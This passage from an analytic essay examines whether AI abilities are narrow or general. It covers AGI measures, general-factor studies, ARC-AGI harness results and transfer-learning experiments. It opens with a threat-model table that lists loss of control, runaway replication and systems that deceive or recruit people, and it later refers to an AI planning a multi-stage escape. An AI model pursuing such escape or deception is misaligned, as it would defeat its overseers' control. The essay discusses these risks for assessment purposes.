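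| Accident caused by misplaced authority | The people who connect the system to weapons or infrastructure | None beyond its task, and narrowness adds to the danger |
| Runaway replication | Nothing, unless people respond too slowly | The ability to copy itself and keep getting past defences |
| Harm by a group of specialised systems | The other systems and whatever coordinates them | Little in most members, but perhaps a lot in a coordinator |
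| Loss of control of a single system | Only people or programs that it can recruit, pay or deceive | Planning, broad knowledge of the world and at least one skill that brings power |

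## Do AI abilities rise together?

Mitchell claims that one skill often predicts another in people, but not in AI systems. This describes a pattern across many systems, while Premise 1, that AI systems are competent only in narrow areas, describes each system by itself. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, gives an example of why these need separate measurements. Two agents each average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other gets four perfect scores and a zero. A ranking by overall ability would place them level, although the second fails one task completely.

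### A score over every possible task

The most ambitious measure of breadth covers every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They used the same contrast as the savant critique. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their formula is:

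Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
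- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ adds up the results for all environments, and Υ(π) is the agent's final score.

The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit of complexity. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment of 3 bits and 0.4 in one of 5 bits. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so they add 0.1 and 0.0125 to the agent's score. The environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because they thought an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations.

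Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Ruling out a shorter program requires knowing what every shorter candidate produces, but some candidates run forever, and no general method identifies all of those in advance. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition and looks for a usable substitute.

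The weights are also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that they depend on which basic computer runs the programs. It also observes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore earn a high score by solving very simple puzzles and still be hopeless at running a company or planning an escape.

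Goldfeder and colleagues also make their point about finite resources against this measure, but a scale can rank systems even if none will ever reach the top.

### Measuring against people

Most later measures use human performance as the standard. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. Above level 0, which is no AI at all, the levels are:

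| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

The table classifies narrow and general systems separately at each level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version in which Deep Blue and AlphaGo are virtuoso narrow systems and the cells for expert and virtuoso general systems are empty.

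A savant system fits this grid badly. The general column requires a minimum level of performance across a wide range of tasks, so a model that programs superbly but reads images no better than an unskilled person could rate as "emerging" in that column and "virtuoso" in the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. This would distinguish a system with three skills from one with three hundred, which matters if a particular harm requires only three.

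*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave models a numerical score. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about many other things. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading psychological model of human abilities, which puts general ability at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

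They chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and gave every ability 10 of the 100 available points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
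| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both weakest at long-term memory storage, which means keeping recently learned information, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections, and using it later. GPT-5's next lowest score is for speed at simple tasks. Its score for memory retrieval, which includes the ability to avoid making things up, is no better than GPT-4's. But seven of the ten scores rose in about two years, including several that have nothing to do with text.

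Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. Their scores support the first claim much better than the second, because the total measures how few gaps a system has but not how strong its best abilities are. No ability can earn more than 10 points, so a model that does mathematics like a good student gets the same mark as one that solves research problems.

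*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that several choices behind the total are discretionary, including the equal weights, the method of combining scores and the conditions for testing memory. The memory conditions could matter a great deal now, because the score of zero for long-term memory may no longer be correct if the notes that a harness saves for later prompts count.

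I know of no published scoring of a 2026 model on these ten abilities.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) took its AI scores from the 2025 table. The totals therefore cover progress only up to GPT-5, and today's leading models may have quite different gaps.

Google DeepMind's follow-up to its grid, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a profile of ten faculties instead of a single total. The faculties include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). For each one, testers would work out what percentage of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education the system outperforms. The paper's profiles are all invented, because good tests of several faculties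 do not exist yet and many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its harness, the software around it. They admit that this makes the model's measured intelligence depend on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 95, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and another scores 65 on all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 65. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is about 44 for the uneven system and still 65 for the even one. Which number to use depends on how the abilities combine to cause harm:

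| Summary | Uneven system | Even system | Question about danger that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95 | 65 | What could a user do who already has the other skills? |
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 65 | How much harm could many users do in total, if each needs only one of the abilities? |
| Geometric mean | 44 | 65 | How likely is the system to get through several stages that each need a different ability? |
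| Lowest score | 10 | 65 | Does the system have a gap that would stop it outright? |

The geometric mean suits a series of stages, such as the ten-stage escape described earlier, because the chances of success multiply. For misuse, the highest score is often the right one to watch, provided it is for a dangerous ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly recommends that governments track advanced hacking, expert virology and autonomous AI research separately, and ignore the question of whether a system has reached AGI.

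*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the Hendrycks scores in stricter ways, using an adjustable exponent, p. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. Lower values of p give low scores more weight. GPT-5 drops from 58 (slightly different from the Hendrycks total) to 16 under the geometric mean and to zero under the harmonic mean. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

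The figure of 16 depends on how Fourati handled zeros. A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory should make its mean zero. He avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten abilities and one zero, a number a thousand times larger would double the result. He also remarks that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but percentages on unrelated tests need not agree.

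His more useful observation is that one gap can matter a lot. If GPT-5's memory score in the table above rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, its arithmetic total would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. Someone who believes that danger requires every ability should therefore pay close attention to small improvements in a system's worst one. A system could seem safe for years because its abilities are uneven, then close its last disabling gap through a modest change, such as a better way of saving notes.

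However, a low score can reflect a task's difficulty rather than a gap in an agent's abilities. Hernández-Orallo therefore checks whether an agent's failures are concentrated among the hardest tasks. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to 5 and none above it, and another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5 on his scale. His measure of spread, which captures how far an agent's successes stray from a clean cut-off, is 0 for the first agent and 5 for the second. He defines generality as one divided by spread, so the second agent's generality is 0.2, while the first is as general as possible.

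A jagged profile resembles the scattered agent, at least if difficulty is measured by human performance. People find the car wash question trivial and olympiad problems hard. Hernández-Orallo also allows difficulty to be measured by the results of a population. If that population consisted of language models, the order of some tasks would change, and the same model might look less erratic. Some of the jaggedness therefore comes from using a human scale, but a plan that depends on an ability the model lacks will fail however difficulty is measured.

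### A general factor across models

Psychologists have asked since 1904 whether human abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers summarise this pattern with factor analysis. For AI, the method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They then look for the one underlying dimension that accounts for the most variation between models. If all the tests correlate positively and this dimension accounts for much of the variation, it is called a general factor.

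Principal component analysis, a closely related method, shows where the percentages come from. If two tests have a correlation of r, the main dimension explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. That is 90 percent for a correlation of 0.8, but it is still 50 percent for a correlation of zero, because there are only two tests to explain. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader also knows the number of tests.

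In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI using public results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, and analysed 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They found a strong general factor. It explained about 66 percent of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), compared with the 40 to 50 percent that Ilić and Gignac report is usual in people. Models with more parameters scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns.

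Two other studies used different collections of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that one dimension explained roughly 80 percent of the variance in standard benchmark scores across dozens of public models, and three explained nearly all of it. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), which covered 29 models and 27 tasks, found that three related factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one.

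Krakauer's own analysis has the highest figure. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although more than half of the table was blank. For the 19 models with results on all of five core tests, one dimension explained 90 percent of the variance. However, scores on one test of programming and one of difficult general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

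Krakauer also found signs that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. That training could explain the drop if it improved mathematics and programming more than other skills. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

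These results seem to contradict Mitchell. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the general factor is larger in models than in people.

### Why scores might rise together anyway

The main objection is that developers trained larger and newer models with more text on every subject, more computing power and better methods, so scores in history and programming could rise together even if learning one did nothing for the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. Krakauer raises this problem himself. He adds that models often learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks, which human test-takers mostly cannot do to the same extent.

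The problem is worse for some studies than others. Krakauer's 19 models cover a period of rapid progress, and their general scores climb steadily with release date. Age is a less likely explanation for the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's larger collection, because half of them had been on the website for less than about five months. Size and training data could still explain the result. Many of the models were also modified versions of the same few originals, so they were not independent cases. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

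The objection matters for deciding whether a model has a single underlying ability, which requires ruling out shared causes. Predicting whether next year's models will be broader doesn't require this, as long as developers keep adding more of everything, because a model that improves at programming will then probably improve at biology too. The cause matters again if a developer tries to build a narrow system. Leaving virology out of the training data should keep a model weak at virology if abilities rise together only because the data covers every subject, but it might not be enough if they depend on a shared underlying ability.

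A general factor also cannot show that any one model is broad. It describes differences between models, so a weakness they all share has no effect on it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model did, that test would have no variation to analyse, and researchers could find a very strong general factor in the remaining scores even though every model had the same disabling gap. The evidence for a general factor therefore counts against the idea that AI skills improve in isolation, but premise 1 could still be true of every model in the sample.

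### One index and many time horizons

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses the fact that scores rise together to put models on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−α(C−D)</sup>), an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available results. Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

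GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and estimated that the top score had been growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These points have no meaning outside the index. The method assumes that one number can describe each model, so the steady rise isn't independent evidence that abilities improve together.

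In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham reported that, after general capability, the biggest pattern in benchmark scores was one that set Anthropic's Claude models apart. Relative to their overall level, they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, and weak at vision and mathematics. Developers' training choices can evidently make one model better at agentic tasks and another better at mathematics, even when their general scores are the same.

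METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared progress across areas including software, mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It used benchmarks to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Horizons in most of these areas were growing exponentially, but from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, and self-driving improved more slowly than the rest.

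Many of these estimates are rough, since METR often had to guess how long the tasks would take people. But they show how abilities can rise together while staying far apart. If horizons double every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times equals about 21 to 27 months of progress. At that rate, a model's weaker skills would reach the present level of its stronger ones in around two years, while the stronger ones would also have improved. The gap would be as wide as before, but a harm that required only the stronger skills' present level in both areas would have become possible. METR's 2026 updates mostly measure software tasks, so they do not establish whether the gap has narrowed.

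## Does skill carry over to new tasks?

Developers can raise many test scores by training a model on many subjects, so good scores across subjects don't show whether learning one subject helps with another. Researchers call that help "transfer". Premise 2, that people do the work of moving AI systems to new areas, depends heavily on how strong transfer is. If it is weak, somebody has to supply data or practice for each new field, whereas strong transfer makes a model broader as a by-product of whatever its developers train it to do.

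### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that high skill at a task does not show that a machine is intelligent, because developers can raise its skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Like Brooks, he thought that one skill is evidence of wider ability in people but not in machines. A person has to learn chess using abilities that also help with other tasks, but a chess program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else, in which case Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who wrote it.

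He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Without some of his weights, the formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

- Skill is the level that the system finally reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task lies from what the system practised. It is 0 if the best solution to the practice problems also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution is almost no help.
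- Prior knowledge is the useful information that the system had before it began to practise, including anything its designers built in.
- Experience is the useful information that it gained from practice.

Two learners might both score 80 on a test of card games, each having started with 50 units of prior knowledge. The first gains 950 units of experience from games so similar to the test that the difficulty is 0.1, so its result is 80 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.008. The second gains 50 units from much less similar games, with a difficulty of 0.5, so its result is 80 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.4. By this measure the second learner is fifty times as intelligent, although an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. Sutskever's two students differ in much the same way.

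The full version of Chollet's intelligence measure uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure knowledge and difficulty, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's score.

Chollet's measure is useful for judging premise 2 and much less useful for judging danger. A system that needed a billion examples to become an expert hacker would score badly on it, but could break into the same computers as one that needed ten. Inefficient learning is reassuring only if it makes the next dangerous skill too slow or expensive to acquire.

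### Three versions of one test

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For example, blue squares scattered across the first grid might rest on the bottom edge of the second, as if they had fallen. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, and each puzzle typically includes two to six examples.

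The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver can't memorise it. Chollet wanted prior knowledge to be roughly equal for people and machines, so he built the puzzles on knowledge close to what he thinks people are born with and required no facts about history or chemistry.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but used puzzles that were harder for AI, often because several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player is given no instructions or goal, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

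The table shows results for the leading general-purpose models on the three versions. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from the standard test software, except those in the last row.

| Test | Model | Date of result | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | December 2024 | 75.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, with 172 times the computing | December 2024 | 87.5 |
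| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's software | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9 |

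The first version went unbeaten for about five years, the second for about sixteen months, and the third for less than six months if the last row counts.

The jump at the end of 2024 came from OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way he had never seen in earlier GPT models. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles, which differ from the test puzzles but share their format.

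"Human level" means something different on each version of ARC-AGI. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

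ARC-AGI-3 has the most complicated scale, because it measures how quickly a player learns. The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If the person took 10 actions, a model that took 20 earns 25 percent, and one that took 100 earns 1 percent. Beating the person earns no bonus. At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, so people can solve all 135 games and still score well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

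The near-zero scores of March 2026 understated what the models could do, because a model that solved a level inefficiently got almost no credit. By September, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels when it ran on the provider's software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

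People remain much cheaper to test. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. AI testing costs tend to fall, though. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per ARC-AGI-2 task, according to ARC Prize, while the best entry in the public competition scored 24 percent at 20 cents a task.

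### What the harness gap means

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, using the same weights both times. The harnesses differ in what information the model can keep between moves.

Under the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The provider's harness also kept the private reasoning behind each move, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record grew too long, this harness replaced older material with a summary, which is called "compaction". OpenAI sells both features to any developer who uses its models and did not design them for ARC.

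In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, OpenAI complained about the official harness used at the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

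OpenAI inferred that the low scores reflected the settings as much as the model. ARC Prize still keeps its standard harness because giving every company the same minimal software makes the comparison fair, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Chollet nevertheless accepts the provider's settings as legitimate. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out only software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

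In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which researchers had written a custom harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The strategy in the harness came from people, and it did not carry over to the second game. Retained reasoning contains no strategy for any game, so it can't explain Astra's success the way the harness explains Claude's high score.

The standard figures are the right ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large gain. But the higher score is more informative for judging what a system can learn in use, because people will run these models with memory. A person who forgot their reasoning after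 every chess move and kept only scribbled notes would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn chess.

ARC Prize's results at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it answers, support this reading. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. On the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, including "none". Longer thinking seems to have helped mainly by letting the model reconstruct what it had already worked out. The provider's harness supplied most of this missing memory through an ordinary software feature.

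TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 percent score to declare the era of AGI. ARC Prize made no such claim, and said that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A defender of AI could accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, because it releases a new version once models master the last. Chollet described that complaint in 2019 and answered that success at a single task was never good evidence. His answer works for chess but less well for ARC, because he designed ARC to measure the ability that he said chess did not. Success at ARC should therefore be some evidence of that ability, provided that the models did not practise for it.

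### Learning to learn, or learning the genre

A small network can score well on ARC puzzles after training only on such puzzles and variations of them. A laboratory at Cognizant, an IT services company, trained one from scratch, without any internet text. It had 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. That is roughly o3's score at the lower setting, although o3 was tested on a different set. Training and testing the network took a little over four hours on one chip.

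This system is a savant that solves ARC puzzles and does nothing else. It can usually work out rules it hasn't seen before, so it has some capacity to generalise, but only within one kind of puzzle. Its score fell to about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore isn't enough to show that a model has a broad ability to learn.

The competition entries relied on similar methods. The winners in 2025 generated large numbers of artificial puzzles and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on them. They also used test-time training, in which software adjusts a model's parameters using the few examples in each test puzzle before the model answers. This lets a system learn during the test, but people had prepared both the practice puzzles and the training procedure specifically for that test.

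Large companies could have done the same for ARC-AGI-3, since both Opus 5 and Astra came out after its format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a partial check on Opus 5, using a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two rivals, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

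One would expect that pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games. Ning draws that comparison, but his test can't identify the training data, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice on games might improve reasoning about games.

Astra raises the same question. TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. It made up far fewer answers than its predecessor on a knowledge test but did worse on a set of economically valuable tasks. A large, general improvement in learning should have raised scores on more of the tests, but most of them measure knowledge and practised skill, so they might not detect it.

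### A law for transfer, from 2021

ARC tests a finished model. To measure transfer directly, researchers have to control what the model learns. The simplest method uses two copies of the same network. Researchers pretrain one copy on a first subject, then train both on a second and measure how much more data the copy without pretraining needs to match the other.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this with English text as the first subject and Python, a programming language, as the second. They called the extra amount the "effective data transferred" and found that it followed a simple law when Python was scarce:

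D<sub>T</sub> = k × D<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> × N<sup>β</sup>

- D<sub>T</sub> is the effective data transferred, in characters.
- D<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary.
- k, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. For text followed by Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

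For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, a million to the power 0.18 is about 12, and 100 million to the power 0.38 is about 1,100. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives roughly 250 million. Training on English first therefore helped this model as much as an additional 250 million characters of Python would have, which is 250 times the amount it was given.

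With ten times as much Python, the transferred amount rises by only half, to about 380 million characters. That is 38 times the Python supplied, a smaller multiple than before, so transfer helps most when examples of the new task are scarce. A model ten times larger would gain about 2.4 times as much from the same text.

The researchers also pretrained models on half text and half code in languages other than Python, which changed k to 210,000 and α to 0.096. In the same example, the transferred amount rises to about 870 million characters, three and a half times as much as from text alone. Related material transferred better, but ordinary prose also helped a great deal.

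Transfer could also be harmful. When there was plenty of Python training data, a small pretrained model sometimes did worse than one trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made it less able to learn. This gives some support to Goldfeder and colleagues' warning about negative transfer.

These numbers are out of date because the models were tiny by today's standards and developers now include large amounts of code in pretraining, so Python is no longer a new subject for any leading model. The law also measures how well the models predicted the next piece of code, which is easier than writing a program that works. The lasting result is that pretraining on one subject can replace most of the data that another would otherwise require. Contrary to Tooby's iron law, learning one subject usually helped with another in these experiments.

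### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Pretraining covers so many subjects that broad transfer from it is unsurprising. Broad transfer would be more surprising from reinforcement learning, which developers use mostly for mathematics and programming. If that training also makes a model better at law or planning, developers don't need a way to score work in every profession.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved similarly in the other areas.

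The models differed in many ways, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Both improved at mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy also did well in other fields, while the fine-tuned copy often lost abilities it had before.

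Their explanation is that imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. To copy another system's solutions, a model has to adopt that system's choice of words throughout, and the changes spread to unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the solutions the model already produces, so it leaves more of the rest of the model intact. The researchers found that the copy trained with reinforcement learning shifted less in both its internal activity and its vocabulary.

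Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15 percent, while imitation reduced it to 3.4 percent. The gain is small and the test covers only a variant of one game, but the result shows that two ways of teaching the same task can have opposite effects on performance in a closely related one.

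The widest comparison is *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025). They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and data tables. They trained Qwen models on different domains and tested them on all six.

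Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, even when they practised in another domain. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when they practised those directly. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. Models that practised all six beat the best comparable public models by an average of 7.9 percentage points at the smaller size and 6.7 at the larger, across 17 tests.

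These findings partly support both sides of the argument about premise 2. Practice in one field can improve a model's performance in another, but mainly where the model already had the relevant knowledge. In fields it barely knew, people still had to build the practice problems. *Logic-RL* (2025) fits this pattern. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model then did better on competition mathematics, one of the fields that Cheng and colleagues found easy to improve.

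Some apparent transfer may not involve learning anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model for mathematics and gave it random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they seem to have amplified this model's existing and useful habit of working through problems in the style of computer code. They did little for models from other families, such as Llama.

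Results differ partly because researchers use different training methods and start with different models. Many of the experiments use Qwen, which may respond unusually well to training. Results also depend on how similar the fields are. A model that has become better at arithmetic will do better on a science test full of calculations, even though science is nominally a new field. Practice can also teach a model to check its work or to write in the format the test requires, which raises scores in several fields without adding expertise in any of them.

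Most of these experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. If the 2021 law applies here, larger models should transfer more. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Opus 5 or Astra because the companies don't release the models or their training data.

### What would count as strong transfer

A gain in a second field is hard to interpret without knowing how much direct training in that field would have achieved. Suppose a model scores 50 on legal problems. Training on mathematics raises the score to 54, while the same amount of training on law raises it to 70. The mathematics training then produces 4 points of improvement against 20 from the law training, a ratio of one fifth. If the ratio were close to one, developers could train the model on whichever field was easiest to grade and get nearly the same improvement in the others, whereas a ratio close to zero would mean training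 it on each field separately.

The comparison also needs a control. Another copy of the model should get the same amount of training that teaches nothing relevant, such as training with the random rewards Shao and colleagues used. If that copy's score also rises to 54, the first copy learned nothing about law from mathematics.

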